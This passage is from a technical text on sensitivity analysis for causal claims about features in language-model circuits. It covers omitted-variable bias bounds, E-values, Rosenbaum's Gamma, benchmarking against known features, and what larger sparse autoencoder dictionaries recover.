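The analyst sets a limit on √(R²₁R²₂) before running the test. They might assume, for example, that predictions from the embedding have at most 10 per cent more squared error than predictions from the full text. Each R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091, so the limit is also 0.091. If the observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, an ordinary test gives overwhelming evidence of a connection. But the test that allows for the lost information does not reject the hypothesis of no connection at the 5 per cent level, because it would do so only if the limit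 were below about 0.087.

Thams and Lundborg also tested the method on texts by a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model wrote a comment on each of 3,000 online posts and, separately, a summary of the same post. The comment and the summary are independent given the post, but their sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.52. Controlling for a standard embedding of the post reduced this only to about 0.22, and controlling for the model's internal states, averaged over tokens, did no better. Thams and Lundborg suggest that the averages may contain less information than the model can get by attending to each token, or that their regressions failed to extract the relevant information, either of which would be a problem for a circuit regression.

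They then generated 20 more comments and summaries per post to estimate the true limit. With that limit, the test never rejected wrongly, but with half of it, the test rejected almost as often as with no allowance. This method requires randomly sampled texts, so it can't be used for activations, which are the same on every run of a prompt.

### Putting the recorded error in the regression

A researcher who has recorded the reconstruction error can run the long regression with it as U, which is better than assuming a value for its strength. The error should come from an earlier layer than P, because a later error may lie on the path from P to the verb.

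The main practical problem is the number of coordinates, which is 512 per token for a residual-stream error in Pythia-70M. A regression with nearly as many regressors as prompts fits noise. When Thams and Lundborg controlled for 384 coordinates with 400 training rows, a test that should have been wrong 5 per cent of the time was wrong 51 per cent of the time. With at least 2,000 observations, it was wrong 7 to 10 per cent of the time. Ridge regression, a common remedy that shrinks all the coefficients, was not a safe alternative, giving a false positive rate of 73 per cent with 1,152 coordinates and 10,000 observations. For their experiments with generated and real text, they required at least 2.5 times as many training rows as coordinates, which means at least 1,280 prompts for 512 coordinates.

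With fewer prompts, the researcher can compress the error into two numbers, a prediction of P and a prediction of m. The researcher fits models that predict each from the error on a separate set of prompts, then uses the predictions as the added regressors. Thams and Lundborg recommend such summaries because they add very little estimation error.

If adding the error lowers the coefficient of P from 0.875 to 0.70, the measured bias is 20 per cent, and P now accounts for 2.8 of the 5.0, or 56 per cent. This measurement is more informative than a bound computed from the error's two R² values, because one part of the error vector may predict P while a different part affects the verb. The researcher still needs a bound for variables omitted from the new regression, such as other layers' errors and discarded features, and should compute f for that bound from the new regression.

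### A network is deterministic

Including more and more of the network eventually makes the bound useless. An error from the same layer as P shows why. A sparse autoencoder with the usual encoder computes the strength of P from the activation x as

P = max(0, w · x + k)

where the vector w and the constant k are fixed after training. We can write x as Pv + r, where r contains the dictionary's constant, every other feature's contribution and the reconstruction error. When P is active, substituting this gives

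P = (w · r + k) / (1 − w · v)

as long as w · v is not exactly 1. If w · v = 0.9 and w · r + k = 0.4, then P must be 4. Anyone who knows the other features and the error can calculate P exactly, so R²_D is 1.

The same problem arises with earlier layers. A network's activations are a fixed function of the prompt, so a variable that contains enough of the previous layer's activations, at enough tokens, determines P completely. The relative bias contains the term R²_D / (1 − R²_D), which grows without limit as R²_D approaches 1. With f = 0.65 and R²_Y fixed at 0.20, the possible change in the coefficient grows with R²_D as follows.

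| R²_D | Possible change in P's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 205% |
| 0.99 | 680% |
| 1 | No limit |

The recorded data for P, X and m cannot rule out any row before the last. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, prove that the observed data are compatible with every combination of R²_Y and R²_D values below 1.

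Statisticians rule out the last row by assumption. Chernozhukov and colleagues require the omitted variable to leave some variation in the treatment, and Freidling and Zhao require a condition on the covariances that has the same effect. Strictly, the assumption also excludes the example with U², but adding independent noise to the treatment satisfies the condition and leaves the bias at zero. The assumption is reasonable for people, since two workers with the same background may choose different training courses for reasons unrelated to their wages, but two runs of a network on the same prompt never differ in this way.

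If U determines P, no two prompts have the same U and different values of P, so the long regression cannot estimate a separate effect of P. An infinite bound reflects this problem and doesn't mean that the effect could be infinite. The bound of Thams and Lundborg stays finite, but when both of its R² values reach 1, its limit on the correlation is also 1, so it excludes no possible value.

### Restricting the omitted variable

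To get a finite bound, the researcher has to specify what kinds of omitted variable the claim is meant to withstand. There would be no reason to believe an arbitrary limit such as R²_D ≤ 0.9, even though it would make the bound finite. The restrictions proposed below have clearer justifications.

One option is to consider only the sentence's background, meaning everything except the subject's number. The researcher writes each sentence with a gap for the noun and chooses singular or plural at random. Suppose half the nouns are plural, and P averages 4 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones. The random choice then contributes a variance of at least 4 that the background cannot predict. If the total variance of P is 5, the background can explain at most a fifth of it, so R²_D cannot exceed 0.20 in a regression without other features. Reversing the sign requires 0.30, so no background variable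 could reverse it. But this restriction excludes other features that respond to the noun's number, which are often the most plausible alternatives to P.

A reconstruction error, unlike a worker's unmeasured ability, has known units, so we can also use Cochran's formula to bound γδ directly, without dividing by 1 − R²_D. Suppose the error affects m linearly, by at most 0.05 logits per unit in any direction, and recorded activations show that the error changes by 4 units for each unit of P. The bias is then at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is 23 per cent of 0.875. This bound remains finite even if the error determines P exactly. We cannot justify the limit of 0.05 from recordings alone, so it has to come from interventions on the error or a proof about the later layers.

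The researcher could also limit U to a few directions in the recorded error and measure how well each predicts P. Freidling and Zhao treat sensitivity analysis in general as an optimisation problem. The researcher writes down constraints on the omitted variable, such as that it explains no more of P than some known feature does, and a computer finds the smallest and largest coefficients that satisfy them. They warn that an interval computed by plugging in estimates from one sample may have no guaranteed confidence level. They recommend repeating the search on many resamples of the data. For a circuit, the researcher would resample whole prompts.

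### Mediation

Features that respond to the noun's number are less of a problem if the regression includes that number. Let N be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The Baron–Kenny approach, the most common form of mediation analysis, uses two regressions:

P = aN + residual

m = dN + bP + residual

The indirect effect through P is ab, and the direct effect is d. If a = 4, b = 0.875 and d = 1.5, the indirect effect is 3.5 and the total effect is 5.0. A parallel feature that responds only to the noun's number now contributes to d instead of inflating P's apparent effect.

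Even when the researcher assigns N at random, a background variable that affects both P and m can bias b. The earlier bias formula then applies to b, with N as one of the controls. Suppose P again has a partial R² of 0.30 with m, and the omitted variable has the same strengths as before. The 23 per cent bias could reduce the indirect effect from 3.5 to 2.7 and raise the direct effect from 1.5 to 2.3. The total stays at 5.0, because background variables cannot bias the effect of a randomly assigned noun.

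In 2010, Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto proposed a different sensitivity parameter for this design, the correlation between the error terms of the two equations. An omitted variable that raises both P and m makes this correlation positive. The tipping point is the error correlation at which P would have no effect on m. Everything left in m after removing N would then be error, so the error correlation would equal the observed correlation between P and m after removing N from both. With a partial R² of 0.30, that correlation is √0.30, or 0.55. One omitted variable could produce it by explaining 55 per cent of the variance of each error. This share differs from the robustness value of 0.47 because R²_Y measures what the variable explains in m after removing P as well as N.

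In ordinary text, the subject's number isn't assigned at random, and plural subjects may occur in different kinds of sentence. An omitted variable may therefore be linked to N as well as to P and m, and Zhang and Ding measure each of the three links with an R² value. Their robustness value for mediation is the smallest cap on all three R² values that would allow an omitted variable to reduce the effect to zero. Strengthening the link to P doesn't always increase the bias, so the researcher has to search all the values up to the cap. Zhang and Ding also extend the method to several mediators, as in a circuit with many features. In that case, a single omitted variable can't represent all the possible ones, because different variables may distort different paths.

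The determinism problem also affects mediation regressions. Once we remove N, all the remaining variation in P comes from the background, so a rich enough background variable explains all of it. The cap of 0.20 from random assignment no longer applies because it depended on variation due to N.

Patching removes this problem because the researcher sets P's value. Changing P to its singular value while the noun stays plural measures P's part of the effect directly, without needing the error correlation or the partial R² values. For one named feature, this takes one extra run per prompt. Mediation regression is therefore worthwhile mainly when the researcher has only recorded activations, or when the mediator is a concept with no single direction to patch. For a large dictionary, a researcher can use a method such as CircuitLasso to find candidate connections, then patch the few that the claim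 depends on.

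## Bounds for yes-or-no outcomes: E-values and Rosenbaum's Γ

The regression bounds apply to a score such as m, which can take any value. Some claims are about which verb the model writes, so each prompt gives only a yes or a no. Epidemiologists often work with outcomes of this kind, because a patient either develops a disease or does not, and they have developed bounds for them. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

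### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In the 1950s, studies found that smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a hidden gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers to explain the difference.

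Suppose smoking is harmless and only carriers of a gene develop lung cancer. Each group's cancer rate is then proportional to its share of carriers, so the gene must be nine times as common among smokers to explain a ninefold difference. If people without the gene also develop cancer, the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers. For example, if 18 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by ten, smokers have only 2.2 times the risk of non-smokers.

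Cornfield's inequality is the general rule that an omitted variable can explain away a risk ratio only if it is at least that many times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed. Nobody knew of anything so closely tied to smoking, and *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the original conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the argument a deathblow to Fisher's hypothesis. Cinelli and colleagues credit the consensus on smoking to a variety of studies with different kinds of evidence. Their account seems fairer, since the inequality rules out only omitted variables below a certain strength.

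### The bounding factor

Cornfield's inequality uses only the omitted variable's link with the cause. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) combines that link with the variable's link to the outcome.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on many prompts and records whether P is active and which verb the model writes. An unlabelled direction U is present on some of the prompts. Let a be the share of prompts with U when P is active, divided by the share with U when P is inactive. Let b be the rate of plural verbs on prompts with U, divided by the rate on prompts without it. If P has no effect on the verb, and f is the share of P-active prompts that have U, the observed risk ratio is

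RR = (1 + (b − 1)f) / (1 + (b − 1)f/a)

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that this ratio increases with f. It is therefore largest at f = 1, when U is present on every prompt where P is active. Substituting f = 1 gives the *bounding factor*, the largest risk ratio that U could produce by itself:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

If P does affect the verb, its true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by B.

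Suppose the model writes the plural verb on 60 per cent of prompts with P active and 20 per cent of those without it, so RR = 3. An omitted direction with a = 2 and b = 4 gives B = 8/5 = 1.6. The true ratio is then at least 3/1.6, or about 1.88, so this direction could explain only part of the association.

Ding and VanderWeele prove the bound for an omitted variable with any number of values and for several omitted variables together. In the general case, a is the largest ratio for any single value of U, and b is the largest ratio between the plural rates at any two values. The phrase "without assumptions" in their title means only that no assumption about U is needed to say how strong it would have to be. Saying that the real U is no stronger than a = 2 and b = 4 is still an assumption.

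*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers an alternative to this bound for yes-or-no outcomes that needs one fewer parameter and can be tighter.

### The E-value

In 2017, VanderWeele and Ding reduced the two parameters to one by asking how large they must be if they are equal. If a = b = w, then B = w²/(2w − 1). Setting this equal to RR gives w² − 2RR·w + RR = 0, and the larger solution is

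E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For RR = 3, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.45. A U that is just strong enough can produce this ratio by itself. Suppose U is present on every prompt where P is active and on 18 per cent of the others, so a is about 5.45. Suppose also that the model writes the plural verb on 60 per cent of prompts with U and 11 per cent of prompts without it, so b is about 5.45. The plural rate is then 60 per cent when P is active and 0.18 × 60 + 0.82 × 11, or about 20 per cent, when P is inactive. The risk ratio is 3 even though P has no effect.

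One of an omitted variable's two links can be weaker than 5.45 if the other is stronger. With a = 4, for example, b must be at least 9. At least one link must reach 5.45 and both must exceed 3, but these conditions are not sufficient. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, a = 5.5 and b = 3.1 meet both conditions, but B is only 2.24. Reporting B for a range of values of a and b is therefore more informative than reporting the E-value alone.

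The E-value, like the robustness value, depends on the claim's threshold. If the claim is that P at least doubles the rate of plural verbs, U only has to reduce the ratio from 3 to 2. That requires B = 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.37.

In a 1958 study of Americans, 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers had lung cancer, a risk ratio of 10.73. A gene with a = b = 10.73 meets Cornfield's condition, but under the joint bound B is only 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91. The E-value is 20.95.

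The estimate also has sampling error, so researchers should calculate a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In the smoking study that end is 8.02, with an E-value of 15.52. If the rates of 60 and 20 per cent came from 100 prompts each, the 95 per cent interval would run from 1.96 to 4.58, and the E-value for the lower end would be 3.34. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that even slight confounding can produce an extremely small p-value in a large study. This is a particular danger with language models, because a researcher can easily run a million prompts.

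The E-value can change with the outcome we count, even for the same data. If we count singular verbs instead of plural ones, the rates are 40 and 80 per cent, the ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. Both calculations are correct, because an omitted variable has to meet both conditions. But a researcher should choose the outcome before seeing the results, or report both E-values.

The other choice is between risk ratios and odds ratios. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios only when the outcome is rare. The approximation therefore works for lung cancer but not for plural verbs, which are common. For 60 against 20 per cent, the risk ratio is 3, but the odds ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.2/0.8) = 6. Using the odds ratio in the E-value formula would give 11.48 instead of 5.45. Leppälä derives bounds that apply to odds ratios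 directly.

### The dispute over E-values

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that the E-value adds no information because it rises almost linearly with the estimated effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts that the E-value is calculated entirely from the estimate, but argues that it is still useful because it gives the strength an omitted variable would need to explain away the estimated effect.

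That answer is right, and the same objection would apply to Cornfield's argument, whose threshold is the risk ratio itself. But if one researcher controls for 3 labelled features, another controls for 300, and both find a ratio of 3, they will report the same E-value, even though the second has probably left out much less. The textbook therefore warns against comparing E-values from different studies.

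Another criticism concerns how common the omitted variable is. Kaufman (2020) objects that the E-value combines a confounder's link with the exposure, its link with the outcome, and its prevalence into one number. In *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) also ask researchers to consider what the E-value assumes about prevalence.

The derivation sets f = 1, which assumes that U is present on every prompt where P is active. If a U with a = b = 5.45 is present on only a fifth of those prompts, it produces a ratio of 1.6 instead of 3. The E-value can therefore make a finding look more fragile than it is. Epidemiologists may have to accept this when they know nothing about a suspected confounder, but circuit researchers can often measure how common an unlabelled direction is, and should then use the formula that includes f.

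Neither side has proposed a cut-off for E-values. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum say no general rule can define a small enough E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that what counts as small enough depends on the exposure, the outcome and the variables already measured.

Because E-values have no cut-off, researchers describe similar values differently. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) compares four medical studies. The researchers in one study thought confounding was not a very plausible explanation for effects with E-values of 1.83 to 3.69. Those in another called effects with E-values of 1.32 to 1.92 moderately robust.

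Xiang and colleagues also gave the 11 effects from these studies to four language models. Three calculated every E-value correctly without the formula in the prompt, but they disagreed about what some of the values meant. Claude judged confounding "highly likely" to explain the effect with an E-value of 1.32, while ChatGPT and Gemini answered "possibly".

The evidence on how researchers use E-values is also mixed. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main results. The survey also included 69 comparison papers without E-values, and VanderWeele and Mathur reply that 52 of these didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They concede that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for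 the interval, and they suspect that some researchers report E-values only when the values are large. They want journals to require some kind of sensitivity analysis.

Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, asks how often an unsuspected confounder has turned out to explain an association in epidemiology. If such cases are few, routine E-values address a rare problem. This objection is weaker for circuits, because the researcher already knows the dictionary has left something out.

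VanderWeele and Mathur concede that several unmeasured confounders can have joint associations so strong that even a large E-value is little evidence of causation. If there are three or four important ones, they think the data are probably unsuitable for the question. A circuit's remainder may contain far more than four, so an E-value for P is worth little until the researcher has controlled for the strongest known alternatives.

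### The whole internal state as the omitted variable

The general definitions of a and b can also make B depend on how finely U is divided. Suppose a researcher records an unlabelled direction only as present or absent, and finds a = 2, b = 4 and B = 1.6. They then divide its strength into four levels. The highest level is 6 times as common when P is active, and the plural rate ranges from 5 per cent at the lowest level to 90 per cent at the highest. Now a = 6, b = 18 and B = 4.7, which is enough to explain away a ratio of 3.

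Dividing U more finely never reduces a or b, because each is a maximum and a broad category averages over the finer ones inside it. If U is the network's whole internal state, the finest division gives every state its own category. Each state either has P active or doesn't, so some states occur only with P active, and a is infinite. If the model always writes its preferred verb, the plural rate is 100 per cent in some states and 0 in others, so b is infinite too. B then has no limit, and this omitted variable is stronger than any E-value requires.

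Sampling the verb from the model's own probabilities only partly solves the problem. If m ranges from −6 to 6 and the choice is limited to the two verbs, the plural probability ranges from 0.25 to 99.75 per cent, so b is about 400. Since a is still infinite, B equals b, which is far above 3.

As with the regression bounds, the researcher therefore has to specify what kind of omitted variable an E-value covers. They could restrict the claim to yes-or-no properties of the sentence, like Fisher's hypothetical gene, which was a single yes-or-no property.

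Randomly assigning the noun's number can justify a much tighter limit. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each sentence gets a singular or a plural noun. In every kind of sentence, P is active on at least 90 per cent of plural nouns and at most 10 per cent of singular ones, and overall it is active on half of the prompts. The chance that P is active is then between 45 and 55 per cent whatever the sentence's background, so no background property can be more than 1.22 (0.55/0.45) times as common when P is active as when it is inactive. By Cornfield's inequality, the background cannot explain a ratio of 3, however strongly it affects the verb. Like the similar limit on partial R², this limit doesn't cover other features that respond to the noun's number.

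### Rosenbaum's Γ for matched prompts

A researcher can match prompts in pairs instead of comparing all P-active prompts with all the others. The two prompts in a pair might have the same length, the same structure and a similar topic, but P is active on only one. Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 method bounds how much the remaining differences could distort the comparison.

*Γ* is the largest factor by which a hidden difference between two paired prompts may multiply the odds that P was active on one rather than the other. If Γ = 1, each prompt was equally likely to be the P-active one. If Γ = 2, the odds could be as high as 2 to 1. In general, the probability that either prompt was the P-active one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

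The method tests the hypothesis that each prompt would have got the same verb whether or not P was active. Only pairs in which one prompt got a plural verb and the other a singular verb are informative. Under the hypothesis, such a pair matches the researcher's prediction only if P happened to be active on the prompt that would have got the plural verb anyway. In the worst case, a hidden difference between the prompts perfectly predicts the verb and raises the probability that P is active on the plural-verb prompt to Γ/(1 + Γ).

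Suppose 40 pairs differ in outcome and 32 of them match the prediction. The worst-case p-value is the probability of getting at least 32 matches in 40 tries if each try matches with probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

| Γ | Highest chance that a pair matches the prediction | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00009 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.048 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 |

With the usual 5 per cent threshold, the tipping point is just above 2. A result can be significant at Γ = 1 and still be much more fragile than this. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies the method to LaLonde's data on a job-training programme, where the p-value is 0.002 at Γ = 1 but the tipping point is only 1.23.

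If the share of pairs matching the prediction stays at 80 per cent, adding pairs raises the tipping point, but never above 4, because at Γ = 4 a hidden difference could produce that share by itself. With 320 matches in 400 pairs, the tipping point would be about 3.2.

One advantage of Γ over the E-value is that the researcher doesn't have to say how strongly the hidden difference affects the outcome, because the test assumes the strongest possible effect. But the test only checks whether P has any effect, so a rejection at Γ = 2 is not evidence that P carries half of the total effect.

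### Hidden differences in edited prompts

Researchers often make prompt pairs by editing a sentence. The treatment is then the edit, such as changing "teacher" to "teachers", and a hidden difference is anything else the edit changes. For example, the plural may be rarer, or the model may split it into more tokens.

Suppose the model tends to write plural verbs after rare nouns, whether those nouns are singular or plural. If the plural noun is the rarer one in two thirds of the pairs, and the pairs are otherwise alike, the hidden difference has strength Γ = 2. If the plural is rarer in every pair, no finite Γ is large enough, because knowing which noun is rarer would always be enough to tell which is plural. The researcher can reduce this problem by including nouns such as "parent", which is usually less common than its plural.

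Γ equals 1 if the researcher assigns the patch at random. Suppose the researcher takes pairs of similar prompts on which P is active, then flips a coin to decide which prompt in each pair gets the singular value of P. Differences between the prompts can't influence the coin, so both have the same odds of being patched. If the unpatched prompt gets the plural verb in 32 of the 40 pairs whose verbs differ, the p-value is 0.00009, with no adjustment necessary for hidden differences between the prompts. However, this test measures the effect of the patch, which may change more than the plural-subject concept.

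A researcher who can patch may not need matched pairs, because two runs of the same prompt, with and without the patch, differ only in the patch. Γ is therefore most useful when the researcher has only recorded activations or edited prompts.

### Worst cases and averages

In recorded data, Γ fails in the same way as the E-value if the hidden variable is detailed enough to determine whether P is active. A finite Γ can still cover the sentence's background. If a coin flip sets the number of each noun independently, the background odds in the earlier example range from 0.45/0.55 to 0.55/0.45, so the odds for two prompts differ by a factor of at most 1.49. A Γ of 1.5 covers every background difference, and the 32 matches in 40 pairs remain significant at that value.

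*Marginal sensitivity models*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, apply a similar limit to prompts that aren't in pairs. The researcher first estimates the chance that P is active from the labelled features. They then assume that knowing U as well could multiply or divide the odds that P is active by at most a chosen factor. For example, if the chance is 60 per cent, the odds are 1.5. A factor of 2 allows odds from 0.75 to 3, or a chance between 43 and 75 per cent. The researcher can use these limits to calculate a range for P's average effect.

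Chernozhukov and colleagues object that E-values and Rosenbaum's Γ both assume more than is needed to bound the bias. Both methods limit the worst case over all the data, whereas the bias in an average effect depends on averages. Even in an ordinary logistic regression with a normally distributed hidden variable, the worst-case odds have no limit, however weak the confounding.

For example, suppose each one-standard-deviation increase in U raises the odds that P is active by 10 per cent. Two prompts that differ by one standard deviation in U have an odds ratio of 1.1, but two that differ by ten have a ratio of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A normally distributed U has no maximum, so no finite Γ is large enough for every possible pair, even though U explains little about P.

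This is a strong objection when the claim is about an average, as most faithfulness and share claims are. For those claims, a partial R² bound allows a few extreme prompts as long as U has little influence overall. Γ is still useful for a small set of matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, because it gives an exact test without assuming any limit on how U affects the verb.

### Which tool fits which data

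| Data | Tool | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on features and errors, score in logits | Four-condition test and tolerance bound | How much the effect depends on the error, and how far the error could change before the claim fails |
| Recorded activations, score in logits | Partial R² bound and robustness value | How much variance an omitted variable would have to explain |
| Recorded activations, yes-or-no outcome | Bounding factor and E-value | The risk ratios an omitted variable would need |
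| Matched or edited prompt pairs, yes-or-no outcome | Rosenbaum's Γ | How far hidden differences could shift the odds before the test fails |
| Unmatched prompts, feature on or off | Marginal sensitivity model | A range for the average effect |
| Matched pairs, patch assigned by coin flip | Ordinary sign test, with Γ = 1 | Whether the patch has any effect |

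## Judging whether an omitted variable could be that strong

The claim that P carries at least half of the effect had a robustness value of 0.17. Few people could say whether an unlabelled direction is likely to explain 17 per cent of the remaining variance in both P and the verb score. Analysts usually address this by *benchmarking*. They leave out a variable they have measured, calculate its strength on the same scale, and estimate how many times stronger an unmeasured variable would have to be to overturn the claim.

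Economists routinely judge how strong an omitted variable could be by comparing it with the observed ones. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, trace the idea to a 2005 study of Catholic schools. They quote a typical conclusion from a later paper on the slave trade, that unobserved variables would have to matter at least three times as much as the observed ones to account for the whole estimate.

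### Leaving out one feature at a time

Suppose the regression of m on P also includes four other labelled features. The numbers for P are again illustrative. The researcher removes one of the four from the dictionary, so its contribution goes back into the reconstruction error, and reruns the regression. The removed feature is now an omitted variable, and the researcher can calculate its two partial R² values.

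These values need a small adjustment. If a feature explains 10 per cent of the variance in P that the other features leave unexplained, only 90 per cent of that variance remains once the feature is back in the regression. A new variable that explained the same amount of variance would therefore explain 0.10/0.90, or 11 per cent, of what remains. The adjustment is only approximate for m, because the regression for m also controls for P. The table gives adjusted values.

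| Feature left out | R²_D (link to P) | R²_Y (link to m) | Largest bias from an equally strong omitted variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural determiner, such as "these" | 0.12 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Another plural noun in the sentence | 0.06 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Clause boundary | 0.01 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Text about education | 0.09 | 0.002 | 2% |

On a graph of R²_Y against R²_D, each feature is a point and each claim has a tipping curve. The share claim fails at a bias of 29 per cent, and all four points are below its curve. But an omitted direction would reach that curve if both its R² values were about 1.5 times those of the determiner feature, and would cancel P's effect altogether if they were about 4.2 times as large as the determiner feature's. The first margin is too small to rely on the share claim safely, but the sign claim is fairly secure against any single direction like these four.

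With patching, the activation is the same vector however the researcher divides it up, so returning a feature to the error does not by itself alter P's effect on m, which is still 3.5. The researcher also has to give the returned feature values from other prompts and record how P's effect changes. If the determiner feature can lower that effect from 3.5 to 3.1, an unlabelled direction would have to lower it two and a half times as much to make the share claim false.

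Removing features one at a time can make them look weak. If two features both respond to plural determiners, either can stand in for the other, so the researcher should remove them together. Removing a feature also differs from never having learned it, because a dictionary trained without a determiner feature would probably have spread some of the information about determiners over its other features, perhaps including P.

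### Whether unknown variables resemble known ones

The main objection to benchmarking is that the known variables may be a poor guide to the unknown ones. A dictionary's features are known because training found them, and whatever made training miss other features may also make those features stronger or weaker causes of the behaviour than the known ones.

Diegert and colleagues point out that data cannot settle this, since they cannot even refute the claim that the bias is zero. They compare the measures of relative strength instead, and count eleven in the literature. They imagine a complete list of variables and let chance decide which ones the analyst observes. A good measure should then have two properties as the list grows:

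- *Consistency*: if the analyst observes exactly half of the variables, the measure approaches 1.
- *Monotonicity*: it settles above 1 if the analyst observes fewer than half, and below 1 if they observe more.

The most widely used measure, which Emily Oster published in 2019, has neither property. It first removes the part of the omitted variables that the observed ones predict, but makes no matching adjustment to the observed variables. When the two groups are correlated, the measure can approach any number, even if the analyst observes exactly half of the variables.

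A measure that Diegert and colleagues proposed themselves, r_X, has both properties. They regress the treatment on all the variables, then divide the standard deviation of the omitted variables' combined contribution by that of the observed variables. With r omitted variables for each observed one, r_X approaches

√(r(r + c) / (1 + rc))

where c depends on how the variables are correlated. If r = 1, the result is 1 for any c. If the variables are uncorrelated, c = 1 and the result is √r. Cinelli and Hazlett's measure, k_X, divides the extra variance in the treatment that the omitted variables explain by the variance that the observed ones explain. It has both properties too, though the proof covers only variables that are all equally and weakly correlated.

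The group also tried the measures on 22 variables from a study of the American frontier and Republican voting, treating these as the complete list. The table shows how often each measure was at most 1 across all possible selections.

| Variables observed | r_X | k_X | Oster's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 22 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 28.7% |
| 11 of 22 | 50.0% | 51.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 of 22 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

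Oster's measure moves in the wrong direction, tending to be larger when the analyst has observed nearly everything. Diegert and colleagues therefore recommend r_X, k_X or any other measure with both properties, but do not say which is best.

Their proofs help a researcher choose a measure, but the researcher still has to judge how large its value could be. The authors do not claim that chance decides what real analysts observe, and it certainly doesn't decide which features a dictionary learns. Even when the 22 variables were split in half at random, r_X ranged from 0.44 to 2.29, so the omitted half was sometimes more than twice as important as the observed half by chance alone.

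The leave-one-out regressions are also robustness checks, which repeat an estimate with slightly different choices. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes summarizing such checks with a *robustness radius*. This is the smallest distance b at which a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis that every alternative coefficient is within b of the main one. Prallon proves that the test is valid in large samples, provided the analyst fixes the list of checks in advance.

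Suppose the main estimate is 0 and one check gives 1.5, each with a standard error of 1. If the two estimates are independent, chance could easily explain the difference and the radius is 0. If their correlation is 0.99, the radius is 1.27. Leave-one-out regressions use the same prompts, so their estimates will usually be highly correlated, and even small differences can be more than chance.

Prallon also converts the radius into the value of r_X at which omitted variables could cause a bias as large as the radius. An analyst who believes that the omitted variables matter at least as much as the choices varied in the checks should allow for an r_X at least that large. The checks therefore give a minimum for the assumed strength but no maximum. Even the minimum depends on that belief, and Prallon repeats the literature's warning that there is no inherent reason to hold it.

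### Features that larger dictionaries recover

Epidemiologists seldom get to see the variables they left out. Interpretability researchers can train a larger dictionary and look at some of theirs.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one, and called the feature "novel" if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) were novel relative to the smallest. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94 per cent of features had a match, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43 per cent.

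They then inserted features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Adding a feature should reduce the reconstruction error if it contains new information and increase the error if it duplicates existing features. Adding all the novel features reduced the squared error by almost 10 per cent. The larger dictionary's error was 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's original error, so roughly half of its advantage came from finer versions of features that the smaller one already had.

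One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and that dictionary's error is 22 per cent higher on text where the feature is active than on other text. For the larger dictionary, the difference is 13 per cent.

Some apparently new features are combinations of old ones. A small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single "blue square" feature, because one active feature is sparser than two. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a match. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel, although it may contain no new information. The stitching test is therefore better evidence of an omitted variable than a low cosine is.

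To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. The second dictionary had 2,304 features, with about four active at a time, and explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task.

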